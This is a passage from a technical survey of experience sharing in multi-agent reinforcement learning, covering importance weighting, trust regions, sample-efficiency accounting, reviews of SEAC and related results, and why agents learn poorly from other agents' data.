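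For simplicity, as Schmitt and colleagues note, the example omits the baseline that actor-critic methods usually subtract from the value of an action. The omission matters here because V-trace would value the situation at 2.5, and subtracting this makes the two terms −0.5 and 0.2 × 2.5 = +0.5, which favour the better action. With three or more actions, though, a mediocre action with its full weight can still beat the best one with a truncated weight.

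Their first remedy is to mix in the agent's own fresh data, which needs no truncation. In the example, if a share α of the data is the receiver's own and both agents visit the situation equally often, the better action appears to be worth 5α + 1 × (1 − α). This exceeds 2 once α is above one quarter. As the receiver comes to favour the better action, truncation removes more of that action's credit, and the required share rises to one third. A wider gap between the actions lowers the required share. In 30 tasks in three-dimensional simulated worlds, a share of one eighth was enough for stable learning, whereas an agent with no fresh data did much worse. SEAC does not truncate its weights, so it doesn't need the receiver's own data for this reason, but a builder who adds truncation should check how small the receiver's own share has become.

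The second remedy is a trust region, in which the receiver ignores transitions from policies too unlike its own. For each transition, LASER computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the receiver's policy and the in-between policy that V-trace would evaluate. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and it is zero when they match. It is 0.004 in the mild case from the table and 0.37 in the severe case, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the first and drop the second. A multi-step return stops at the first transition that exceeds the threshold.

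The receiver can drop the noisiest senders' data this way without biasing its estimate, because with exact importance weights every sender's data estimates the same value. But the test for dropping data must depend only on the situation and the two policies. If it depended on the weight of the action taken, it would remove some actions more often than others and bias the result. LASER therefore stores the sender's probabilities for all the actions, including those the sender did not take.

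Without the trust region, agents that shared a buffer did worse than agents without any replay, and raising V-trace's ceiling to reduce the bias did not help. With the trust region, nine agents that shared a buffer while learning 57 Atari games reached a median score of 370% of human performance after 50 million steps each, against 233% when each had its own buffer. Both figures are for the best agent in the group. After 60 million steps each, or 540 million in total, the sharing agents reached 423%. A single LASER agent, without sharing but with a previously tuned training schedule, reached 431% in 200 million steps. Sharing reduced the steps each agent needed but not the total, which is useful if all nine agents have to run anyway.

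If the agents use recurrent networks, B's network can't use the internal state of A's network. LASER therefore recomputes the state by running each shared episode from the beginning through the receiver's current network. This adds one forward pass per learning step and requires A to send whole episodes rather than selected transitions.

### Q-learning and policies without probabilities

Q-learning needs no weights, because its target assumes that the best available action follows:

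y = r + γ max Q(o′, a′)

Christianos and colleagues describe a Q-learning version of SEAC in which each agent draws an equal number of transitions from every agent's buffer and uses its ordinary loss, which does not include the sender's action probabilities. The batch stays the same size, so sharing does not increase the amount of training. In their tests, the benefit was smaller than with SEAC, and learning was less stable.

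The one-step target needs no importance weight, but this assumes that the agent can estimate Q accurately. A neural network has to extrapolate the value of actions missing from the data. If A always turns left at a junction and B's policy now turns right there, B's value for the right turn is extrapolated, and B uses it in its targets for earlier steps. Any error in it can then spread through B's other values.

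Saglam, Cicek and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Robust Experience Sharing for Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found this problem to be severe in robot control with continuous actions, such as joint torques. Their agents also use off-policy learning, but each has a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action for each observation. There are no action probabilities to divide, so they replace the importance weight with a measure of similarity. Their method, DASE, computes it for each training batch:

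1. The receiver takes the observations in the other agents' transitions and works out what it would do now.
2. It subtracts its own actions from the recorded ones.
3. It fits a bell curve (in several dimensions) to the differences.
4. It computes the divergence d between this curve and one centred on zero whose spread matches the random noise the agents add to explore.
5. It multiplies all the transitions from other agents by e⁻ᵈ.

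If the recorded actions differ from the receiver's only by exploration noise, the divergence d is near zero and the data has nearly full weight. A divergence of 1 reduces the weight to 0.37.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, two agents with small buffers earned an average return of 5,123 with the weight and 818 without it. The return rose further with more agents, reaching 5,877 with ten. Given these results, it is risky to assume that an off-policy algorithm can learn well from any other agent's data without weighting it.

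DASE's weight only scales the foreign data down, and cannot restore the receiver's proportions as an importance weight does. All the foreign transitions in a batch also get the same weight, so a few transitions from a very similar agent lose influence if the rest come from dissimilar ones. Saglam and colleagues say the Jensen–Shannon divergence they use ranges up to infinity, but under its standard definition it never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), which would keep every weight at 0.5 or above. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check which version the code computes.

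*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related exponential damping on importance weights between differing language models.

### Choosing senders by policy distance

*Off-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) screens other agents' data by agent, rather than by transition as LASER does. Agent B may use agent A's experience only if the KL divergence between their policies stays below a threshold σ in every situation. B uses its own experience with a set probability and splits the remaining probability equally among the agents that qualify. If the set probability is 0.7 and only A and C qualify, B uses A's data 15% of the time and C's 15% of the time.

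The agents update one after another. Each update contains the receiver's probability divided by the sender's, as in SEAC, and a second ratio that accounts for the agents that have already changed their policies in the same round. This second ratio covers changes since the data was collected, but not the fact that the partner would treat one robot differently from another at the doorway.

The theory gives a lower bound on the improvement in the team's expected return from one round of updates. For each agent, the bound contains the estimated gain minus C times the largest KL divergence, with

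C = 4γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest advantage, meaning the most by which any joint action is better or worse than average. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. A divergence of 0.01 then costs 396, in a task where the discounted return cannot exceed 100 if every reward is at most 1. The bound therefore guarantees improvement only for minute changes of policy.

Chen and colleagues also state a theorem of "approximate monotonic improvement". As written, its inequality requires the return to keep rising by a fixed amount in every late round, which is impossible for a bounded return. They presumably meant that any fall should be small. Their two practical algorithms also depart from the theory, because one limits the average divergence instead of the largest and the other clips the weights. The theory supports the general idea of learning from similar agents, but it does not provide a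 threshold for builders to use.

In one maze experiment, a red and a black agent could each enter cells closed to the other. With a threshold of 0.01, the agents used only their own data and learned slowly. A threshold of 0.1 sped up learning, while 1 and 10 let in data that interfered with the updates. Using their own data 70% of the time worked slightly better than 40%, and both worked better than 20% or 100%. A second maze added a blue agent, whose best route differed only slightly from the black agent's. The black and blue agents could share data and still find the best routes, but when the black agent shared with the red one, the agents got stuck on poor routes.

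In a football simulator, the method made no clear difference in two easy scenarios. In the harder of two counter-attack scenarios, the version with clipped weights scored 62.5 and the version with limited divergence scored 89.1. HAPPO, which uses the same kind of sequential update but trains each agent only on its own data, scored 13.5. HAPPO is the closest comparison because the clipped version reduces to it when agents use only their own data. SEAC scored 36.4, but that gap is harder to interpret because the new algorithms also use an advantage function for the team's joint action, which SEAC as published does not have.

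That advantage function requires a common team reward and a central program with access to the global state and every agent's actions, so four robots that only exchange records can't use the method.

Another option is to keep the agents' policies close during training. *SAPG* (2024) trains several policies in 24,576 parallel simulations. One policy, the leader, learns from everyone's data with importance weights, while the followers learn from their own. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, found that some followers drifted so far from the leader that their data contributed little. They prove a useful inequality:

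average of |w − 1| ≤ √(2 × KL divergence)

In the mild case from the table, the divergence from behaviour policy to trained policy is 0.020, so the bound is 0.202, and the actual average is 0.2. Limiting the divergence therefore keeps the weights near 1. Shitanda and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each follower towards the leader, and a reward for followers that remain distinguishable, so that they do not all explore the same thing. Their method learned faster and reached higher final performance than SAPG on several robot tasks, including manipulation with a dexterous hand.

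For warehouse robots, such a penalty can prevent useful specialisation. SAPG needs only one good final policy, whereas robot B may serve its aisles best by behaving very differently from robot A. Measuring the divergence also requires access to the other robot's policy, or at least to its action probabilities in many situations.

### What the extra data costs

SEAC's agents have no extra networks to train, but they have more data to process. Christianos and colleagues report that this adds less than 3% to the running time, which is true only on average. Across ten tasks, processor time rose by 0.4% to 3.9%, averaging 2.8%, and the increase exceeded 3% in four tasks. The increase was small because the networks had only two layers of 64 units and the simulator took up most of the time. StarCraft, the slowest simulator, had the smallest increase.

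The group's total processing load grows with the square of the number of agents. Four robots process 16 trajectories per round instead of 4, and forty process 1,600 instead of 40. If network updates took half the running time, as they might with camera images, four times as many updates would make training take 2.5 times as long. The Q-learning version avoids this by keeping the batch size fixed, but it uses less of each agent's own data as a result.

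DASE is a warning about engineering overhead. Training one agent with a standard algorithm called TD3 took 96 minutes. Two agents that shared a buffer took 254 minutes as separate processes and 465 minutes as threads of one process. Saglam and colleagues had expected the process version to take about twice as long as a single agent, and blame the excess on moving data to and from simulators that run on the processor. (Their table labels these results as percentage increases, but the numbers are ratios: 266% means 2.66 times the original time.)

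The methods also differ in what a sender has to provide and in how many settings someone has to tune:

| Method | What the receiver needs besides the transition | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with shared buffers | Nothing | Share drawn from each buffer |
| SEAC | Probability of the action taken | λ |
| V-trace | Probability of the action taken | Two ceilings |
| LASER | Probabilities of all actions, whole episodes if the agent has a memory | Ceilings, share of own data, KL threshold |
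| DASE | Nothing | Assumed exploration noise |
| Off-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization | The other agents' policies and a joint advantage function | σ, share of own data |

SEAC's single coefficient is enough when the agents' policies stay close together, and in that case the claim of little extra complexity is fair. When policies diverge, the builder has to add a threshold or a ceiling and tune it. The reported time savings don't include the training runs this tuning takes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on both their settings.

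Sending the action probability takes little bandwidth, since it is one number and the observation sent with it may be a whole image. The sender has to record the probability when it acts, because its policy will have changed by the time another agent requests the data. The probability also reveals more about the sender's policy than the action alone does, which matters if the sender's owner wants to keep that policy private.

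## Measuring how much sharing speeds up learning

Sharing is worth its extra processing and tuning only if the agents learn faster, and how much faster depends on what one counts. Suppose four robots train in one warehouse for a million time steps, and each robot acts once per step. Three counts describe the run:

| Count | Independent learning | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint environment steps | 1 million | 1 million |
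| Interactions per agent | 1 million | 1 million |
| Transitions each agent trains on | 1 million | 4 million |

In a run of fixed length, sharing changes how many transitions each robot trains on, but not how many it collects. If four robots each collect one million transitions and send a fraction β of them to each of the others, each robot trains on 1 + 3β million. The total, counting repeats, is higher if a robot draws the same transitions from a replay buffer several times.

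The number of interactions per robot equals the number of environment steps because all four robots act in the same warehouse. If each robot had its own warehouse, each would still interact a million times, but the experiment would use four million environment steps.

For physical robots, interaction costs time and wear, while training on a transition costs only computation, so it can make sense to save the first by spending more of the second. Comparing the counts also shows how useful the borrowed data is. Suppose independent learners reach ten deliveries per episode after a million steps. If sharing robots get there after 250,000 steps, each has trained on 250,000 transitions of its own and 750,000 borrowed ones, so a borrowed transition was worth as much as an own one. If they need 400,000 steps, then 1.2 million borrowed transitions replaced 600,000 own ones, and each was worth half.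 (This treats learning as a matter of data volume alone, which is only roughly true.)

### SEAC's results from 2020

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC on ten tasks with sparse rewards: four in the warehouse, four in level-based foraging, the predator task and a StarCraft battle between two teams of three marines. They ran five random seeds per method and compared SEAC with two baselines. In the first, each agent learned independently with the same actor-critic algorithm. In the second, every agent acted with a copy of a single network trained on all the agents' data.

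On six of the tasks they also ran three established methods: MADDPG, QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team, and ROMA, in which agents develop roles. The mean scores on those six tasks were:

| Task | Independent | Shared network | SEAC | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 10×20, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 10×11, four robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.01 |
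| Foraging, 15×15, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, 8×8, two agents, all must load | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 (QMIX) |
| Predators | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 2.04 (MADDPG) |
| StarCraft | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The warehouse score is the number of deliveries the whole team makes in 500 steps, and the foraging score is the share of food collected. Both scores are for the best policy saved during each run, which may not be the final one.

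In the larger warehouse, SEAC's robots made 74% more deliveries than independent learners and two and a half times as many as robots with a shared network. The standard deviations across seeds were below 2, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller warehouse gives less clear evidence, because SEAC led independent learning by 5.0 deliveries, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 5.6, and a standard t-test on five seeds gives a p-value of about 0.13.

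Christianos and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that SEAC outperformed all the other methods in ten tasks. They found no significant difference between SEAC and the two baselines on the easiest foraging task. QMIX had a higher average than SEAC on the cooperative foraging task, though its results varied so much that Christianos and colleagues call the two comparable. MADDPG matched SEAC on the predator task. No method solved the StarCraft task, where a win was worth 1 and a defeat −1. SEAC scored close to zero there because its marines had learned to run away.

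Training time and settings might explain the zeros in the last column. Christianos and colleagues also gave QMIX and ROMA the sum of the individual rewards, because both require a common team reward. That change alone probably doesn't explain the zeros, because independent learners still learned the easiest warehouse task with a summed reward. In *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), default settings produced no learning after two million steps, but QMIX reached a return of 3.25 in a warehouse with two robots after 20 to 30 million. It reached 2.10 in a small warehouse with four robots, so it can learn such tasks, although that return is far below SEAC's 23.96.

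The comparison with independent learners is fairer. Christianos and colleagues tuned the settings only for the independent learners, on the warehouse tasks, and used the same settings for SEAC and the shared network, which if anything favoured the independent learners.

### Why learning starts earlier

In the warehouse tasks, SEAC's learning curve began to rise after roughly 1/N of the steps that independent learners needed, where N is the number of agents. Simple probability gives about the same figure. If an untrained robot has a 1% chance of making a delivery in an episode, its first delivery takes 100 episodes on average. The chance that at least one of four robots makes a delivery in an episode is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, so the first delivery by any of them takes about 25 episodes on average, and with sharing all four learn from it.

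The same calculation shows why sharing helps little on easy tasks. If each robot succeeds in half of its episodes, a lone robot waits two episodes on average for a success and a group of four waits 1.07, so sharing saves less than one episode. Castagna observed this pattern across four environments, from balancing a pole to dispatching shared taxis. Transferring experience helped modestly in the simple environments and much more in the complex ones.

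When N agents share trajectories, each may start learning earlier without reaching a good policy N times as fast. Christianos and colleagues report saving up to 70% of training steps, which is a speedup of 3.3. With four agents, that speedup would make a transition borrowed from another agent worth about 0.78 of one the agent collected itself.

### What the shared network rules out

Each SEAC agent trains on N times as much data as an independent learner, which can explain SEAC's early speed but not its higher final returns. The shared network also trains on all the agents' trajectories. It learned about as quickly as SEAC at first but levelled off at lower returns, and in both four-robot warehouses it ended below even the independent learners. Christianos and colleagues' explanation is that agents with identical policies cannot develop the different behaviours that coordination requires.

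This control does not rule out every other explanation, because SEAC has four networks to the baseline's one and does four times as much gradient computation in total. A shared network is also not always such a weak baseline. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared nine algorithms with and without a shared network. Sharing the network raised average returns in every environment except simple matrix games, and in the warehouse and foraging tasks it helped most where rewards were sparsest. The differences in the averages did not look statistically significant, but several individual differences did.

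In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), separate networks failed to learn some warehouse tasks at all, and sharing a network only within groups of similar agents gave the best results there. A stronger control for SEAC would therefore be a shared network that receives the agent's number as an input, or one network per group, so that agents can take different roles.

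### Do agents coordinate better if they improve together?

Christianos and colleagues conjecture that SEAC achieves higher final returns because its agents improve at similar rates while remaining free to learn different policies. When robots learned independently in the 10×20 warehouse, they improved at different speeds, and the slowest ended with the lowest return. A robot that learns early can fulfil all the requests itself, which leaves the others with even fewer rewards to learn from. In the predator task, a skilled hunter gets no reward if its partners are still wandering. In the StarCraft battle, a marine that fights alone loses and may wrongly learn that fighting is never worthwhile.

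The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Agents that share data learn faster and at similar rates, so the experiments don't show which of the two raises the final return. One test would be to have four robots share data as usual but start training one of them several million steps late. If equal progress matters, the other three should reach a lower final return than in a normal run, even after the fourth has caught up.

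Such a test should also measure coordination directly. *Coordination Matters* (2026) reports failed attempts to load food and cancelled robot movements alongside the total return. If SEAC's robots coordinate better, they should get in each other's way less often per delivery.

### Sharing with equal training samples

The Q-learning version of SEAC removes the difference in training volume by using batches the same size as an independent Q-learner's, so only the source of the data changes. With four agents, three quarters of each batch comes from the other three agents.

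Christianos and colleagues compared Q-learning with and without sharing on one warehouse task and one foraging task, using five seeds. In the warehouse, sharing considerably reduced the variation between runs but had no significant effect on the average return. In foraging, sharing raised the average return significantly, and the sharing version exceeded shared experience actor-critic (SEAC) at its best evaluation. Both Q-learning methods varied much more between seeds than the actor-critic methods did.

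The foraging result is good evidence that more varied experience can help even without extra training. The weaker warehouse result might mean that much of SEAC's gain comes from training on more data, or it might be due to the variant's different learning algorithm. Running SEAC with a random quarter of the pooled data at each update could separate the two explanations.

### Theory for agents in separate copies

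In concurrent reinforcement learning, several agents explore copies of one environment at the same time and pool their data. The copies do not interact, as when four robots each work in a separate but identical warehouse.

*Concurrent PAC RL* (Guo and Brunskill, 2015) analyses a simple form of sharing. Its algorithm keeps confidence intervals for the rewards and transition probabilities, and acts as if the most favourable values within them were true. This draws agents towards situations they know little about. The only change from the single-agent version is that all agents contribute to the same estimates.

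They counted mistakes, meaning actions that are worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε. For K agents, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their upper bounds on the total number of mistakes are:

Without sharing: C × K × B

With sharing: C × (B + K − 1)

Here B = S / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) and C = SA / (ε(1 − γ)²), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. B reflects the experience needed to learn about the environment. Agents that pool their data need it only once between them, while K separate learners need it K times. The term K − 1 arises because the agents act at the same moment. If a hundred agents start in the same place and all try the same bad action, ninety-nine of those tries are largely wasted, because no agent has seen the result yet.

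Dividing the first bound by the second gives the speedup, KB / (B + K − 1). If B were 1,000, the speedup would be 3.99 with four agents, 500 with a thousand, and 990 with a hundred thousand. It grows almost linearly while K is far below B, then levels off toward B.

Even with only nine states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, B is nine million, so by the formula no real fleet would reach the ceiling. But the formula is a ratio of two upper bounds, not a measured speedup, and Guo and Brunskill acknowledge that such bounds are very conservative. They also ran a small experiment on a 3-by-3 grid, averaging over 100 runs of 10,000 steps each. With shared data, ten agents made only slightly more mistakes in total than one agent did. This is close to ideal, since ten separate learners would make ten times as many mistakes as one.

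The result extends to environments that come in several unknown types. The agents first explore, then group the environments whose estimated rewards and transitions agree, and share data only within a group. The gain stays near-linear if the types differ clearly enough and every state remains reachable. A company whose warehouses have a few standard layouts could use this method.

### Dividing up the exploration

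Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) showed in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* that pooling data can achieve very little if the agents explore badly as a group. They argue that agents need three properties: adaptivity (using new data as soon as it arrives), commitment (carrying through a plan that takes many steps), and diversity (exploring different things).

A problem with ten corridors, each with an unknown reward at the end, shows why diversity matters. An agent that enters one corridor cannot switch to another. Optimistic agents, like those of Guo and Brunskill, compute the same estimates from the same data, so they all enter the corridor with the most uncertain reward and move on only when enough results have come back. In simulations, 100 agents that spread out across the corridors did as well on average as 100,000 optimistic ones.

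An agent can also vary its behaviour too much. In another of their problems, a chain has a large reward at one end and an equally large penalty at the other, and the agents don't know which is which. An agent that makes a new guess at every step about which end has the reward keeps turning round and rarely reaches either end. Adding more such agents did not help.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, seed sampling, gives every agent a random seed that it keeps for the whole episode. The agent combines its seed with the pooled data to form a plausible model of the environment, then follows the best plan under that model. Agents with different seeds explore different places, and each explores consistently because its seed is fixed, while new data still updates every agent's model. In a harder problem, 10,000 agents had to find the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network. The researchers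 measured regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour. Compared with seed sampling, total regret was 49.9% higher for the optimistic agents and 191% higher for agents that guessed a new model at each step.

These problems are small, and the agents start with correct probabilities for what they might find. SEAC has no comparable mechanism, and training on the same data makes its agents' policies more similar. A large fleet may therefore need a more deliberate way to keep its agents' policies different.

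Later theory expresses the gain in terms of regret, or reward lost. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* that with N agents, regret per agent falls in proportion to 1/√N. Four agents would each lose half as much reward as a lone learner, which is consistent with a fourfold speedup. After T episodes, a lone learner's average loss per episode is proportional to 1/√T. With N agents it is proportional to 1/√(NT), which the lone learner reaches only after N times as many episodes. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing whether each reports steps saved or reward lost.

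### When N agents gain less than N-fold

The limits are easier to see in results for bandits, problems where each choice leads directly to a reward and has no later consequences. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) treats N parallel agents as one agent that can revise its policy only after every N choices. The delay adds a loss that grows with √N but becomes negligible in a long run. In *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025), the bound on each agent's regret has one part that shrinks as agents are added and another that doesn't, so beyond some point extra agents hardly help. Both results agree with Guo and Brunskill's formula. Sharing is least efficient early in training and in very large groups, when many agents act on the same incomplete information.

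Robots in a single warehouse can fall short of an N-fold gain for further reasons, which these theorems exclude. They block one another and compete for a limited number of requests, so each robot's experience gets worse as the fleet grows. Robots working side by side also record much the same events, and four records of one traffic jam contain less information than records of four separate jams. If the robots' policies diverge, importance weighting also discards part of the data. However, sharing a warehouse can produce more than an N-fold gain on a task that needs several competent agents at once. In the predator task, independent learners never learned to catch the prey, so SEAC's advantage over them can't be expressed as a finite ratio.

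### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have used SEAC more than they have tested it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) trained agents with SEAC and with independent actor-critic on warehouse and foraging tasks, for up to 400 million steps, but only to obtain policies to explain. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven algorithms on environments that included harder versions of the same two, but did not include SEAC. Many algorithms that led on StarCraft and simulated football did worse than standard baselines on fully cooperative tasks, so a gain from sharing in one environment may also fail to carry over to another.

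Bapoo and Nyirenda (2026), in *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of three, five and ten agents with separate networks and a shared replay buffer. They tested three learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. With Greedy Actor-Critic, the average return on a football task rose from −8.55 for a single agent to −7.91 for three and −7.89 for five, but did not improve further with ten. With the other two algorithms, it barely changed.

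However, both tasks accept only one action at a time. Each agent proposed an action and the program merged the proposals into one, so every step produced a single transition, whether the group had three agents or ten. Extra agents added networks and computation but no interaction with the environment. The levelling off after five agents is therefore weak evidence of how many independently acting robots should share data. On the other task, training took six hours with ten agents and 41 minutes with one.

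The significance tests compare the three multi-agent algorithms with one another, not each with its own single-agent version. The variation between runs on the football task still allows a rough check. Runs within each multi-agent group had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If single-agent runs varied as much, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.045. The gain for Greedy Actor-Critic is far larger than this standard error, but most of the changes for the other two algorithms are small enough to be random variation.

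### Controls for a credible claim

None of these later studies repeats SEAC's original comparison, so a builder should run the controls on the intended task. Each one tests a different explanation for an apparent gain:

| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Each network trains on more data | One shared network, with the agent's number as an input |
| The agents do more gradient computation | Independent learners that reuse their own data until the computation is equal |
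| Borrowed data is as good as own data | Independent learners with N times as much interaction |
| The baseline has poor settings | The same number of tuning runs for every method |
| Agents coordinate better | Blocked moves and failed joint actions per success |

The third comparison gives a useful upper bound on the benefit of sharing. If sharing robots match independent learners that each interacted four times as much, better weighting or selection of the data can add little.

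All methods should get the same number of joint steps, and the report should also give interactions per agent, training transitions and running time. To measure speedup, the builder should fix a target return before the runs and count the steps each method needs to reach it. The final return should be reported separately, since a method can start learning sooner and still finish with a lower return, as the shared network did. The environment version matters too. The official SEAC code, uoe-agents' *Shared Experience Actor Critic*, uses version 1 of the two-robot warehouse, while *MARL Warehouse Robots* reports its 3.25 for version 2.

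Five seeds are enough to confirm a gain as large as the one in the 10×20 warehouse, but too few to confirm a modest one. In the 10×11 warehouse, the gap was 5.0 deliveries. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level would require about 13 seeds per method.

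## Recognising when other agents' data slows learning

An agent can learn badly from data that is valid, plentiful and good enough for another agent to learn from. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) demonstrated this with two learners that trained on the same data but performed very differently.

### The tandem experiments

The idea for tandem reinforcement learning came from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein. Two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement learned to see properly. In tandem reinforcement learning, an active agent acts in the environment and learns as usual. A passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order, but it acts only in tests and contributes no data. Both agents use the same network design and learning rule, and their networks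 differ only in their random starting values.

Both agents used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, on 57 Atari games. Training ran for 200 rounds of a million steps each, and both agents were tested after every round. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of the recorded states, averaged over the games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but less so for other actions.

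A second version, the forked tandem, removed the difference in starting values. The researchers trained one agent normally, copied it and froze the original. The original kept acting, and the copy trained on the data this produced. The copy therefore started with a good policy and data from that same policy, yet its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. Its performance still fell, but more slowly, when it trained instead on the original's last replay buffer, which held data from many successive policies.

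In an experiment where the second agent also collected data, each agent filled its own buffer and the second agent drew its batches from both. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the second agent's data was its own, and disappeared when half was.

### Errors that nobody's data corrects

Suppose robot A nearly always turns left at a junction. Turning left is worth 0.6, while turning right leads into a blocked aisle and is worth only 0.1. A's records contain hardly any right turns, so robot B's network has to estimate their value from other situations, and its estimate happens to be 0.8.

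If B acts for itself, it turns right and finds that the turn is worth 0.1. Correcting half the error lowers its estimate for turning right from 0.8 to 0.45, so it then prefers to turn left. If B trains only on A's records, each new left turn confirms its estimate of 0.6 for turning left, but no record corrects its estimate of 0.8 for turning right. The target for the step before the junction therefore becomes 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79 instead of 0.59. An underestimate would do less damage, because B would not choose that action.

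A's network makes such mistakes too, but A acts on them and records the results. Training on those records corrects A's mistakes but not B's, which are different. Random exploration fills few of the gaps in the records. If A acts at random 1% of the time and has four actions, it tries any particular one at random on only 0.25% of its visits to a state.

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes: bootstrapping (the use of an agent's own value estimates in its targets), the distribution of the data, and the network's tendency to generalise wrongly. To test bootstrapping, they gave the passive agent the active agent's targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but most of the performance gap remained. In a forked version of the experiment, the copy learned by regression on the returns that the original obtained, so its targets contained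 no estimates. Its error on the data fell, yet its performance still collapsed, which shows that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but does not cause it.

The other two causes have better support. The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent explored more, since the data then covered more actions. It also did better when it shared the lower layers of the active agent's network and trained only the rest, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer. More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.

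These experiments used Q-learning. Shared Experience Actor-Critic is probably less prone to this kind of error, because its agents estimate the value of states rather than actions and always train on their own fresh data as well.

Agents that learn a model of the environment can also do worse when they train on another agent's data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem test with DreamerV3, which learns such a model and trains its policy inside it. Passive agents did worse in many of 31 tasks because they ended up in places the data hardly covered. In a small maze, the cells on the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in its data, compared with 37 for those on the passive agent's route. Passive agents did even worse when they received only the second half of the active agent's data, which came from its more skilled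 period. This is a reason not to share only successful trajectories.

### Ten agents and one buffer

In most sharing systems every agent collects some data, so none is fully passive. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) that other agents' data can still slow learning. They trained ten agents with separate networks on one shared replay buffer. A randomly chosen agent acted in each episode, so each agent collected about a tenth of the data it trained on. They compared these agents with a single agent that collected the same total amount of data by itself.

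The individual members did worse than the single agent in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control. Lin and colleagues call this loss the "curse of diversity". The ten agents often made up for the loss when they combined their choices during tests, by voting or averaging, but robots that each act alone cannot do this. Earlier studies often reported only the combined result, which helps explain why they missed the problem.

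To find the cause, Lin and colleagues used a "p%-tandem" test, in which the passive agent acts in p% of the episodes and the active agent acts in the rest. With p = 10, the passive agent produces a tenth of the data, as each member of the group of ten does, but the other nine tenths come from one policy instead of nine.

When agents differ more, their data covers more situations and actions but looks less like what any one of them would do. The tandem test separates these two effects. Both agents train on identical batches, so coverage is the same, but 90% of the data is familiar to the active agent and only 10% to the passive one. The passive agent did much worse, so unfamiliar data is harmful even when coverage is equal. The gap was about as large as the one between the single agent and the group members, and the two gaps tended to appear in the same games.

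The test does not show whether wider coverage helps, but the group members outperformed the passive agent, although data from nine other policies was probably even less familiar to them. Lin and colleagues conclude that the wider coverage was probably very beneficial.

In the Atari experiments, which ran for 200 million frames, each group member had about 20 million frames of its own and 180 million from others, while the single agent had 200 million of its own. The members' worse performance therefore shows that a borrowed frame is worth less than one the agent collected itself, but not that a member would have learned better from its own 20 million frames alone. That second comparison is the one that matters to the owner of four robots that have to run anyway. Schmitt and colleagues did find that agents sharing a buffer without a trust region learned worse than they would have from their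 own data alone.

### Remedies and their costs

A larger buffer keeps more of each agent's own data and covers more actions. It reduced the loss in two MuJoCo tasks, Humanoid and Walker, but not in Ant, and the loss largely remained in the four Atari games that Lin and colleagues tested. A larger buffer also needs more memory. A million greyscale Atari frames of 84 by 84 pixels take up about 7 gigabytes, and four million take up 28. With larger buffers, robots that share a warehouse would also keep more records of how their partners used to behave.

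Using fewer agents increases the fraction of training data that each agent collected itself, and sharing some network layers makes the agents more alike. Both changes improved the individual agents on the four games but reduced the benefit of voting. Even a fleet that doesn't vote would have fewer independent discoveries to learn from. Shared layers also require the robots to exchange parameters or gradients throughout training.

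Lin and colleagues propose Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL), which is meant to give agents the benefit of shared layers without sharing them. Each agent's network has an extra output for every other agent, trained to predict that agent's values. The agent never acts on these predictions, but learning them forces its lower layers to represent actions that are important to the other agents. In Humanoid with a small buffer, CERL cut the gap between a group member and a single agent from roughly 3,000 points to around 500. With ten agents on Atari, it added at most 5% to the number of parameters and hardly any running time.

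These figures come from one program that held all ten networks. To compute the targets for its extra outputs in CERL, robot B needs A, C and D's value estimates for the next observation in every transition it trains on. The others would have to send those estimates, or copies of their networks, and keep them up to date, which is easy in a simulator but takes a lot of bandwidth over a radio link.

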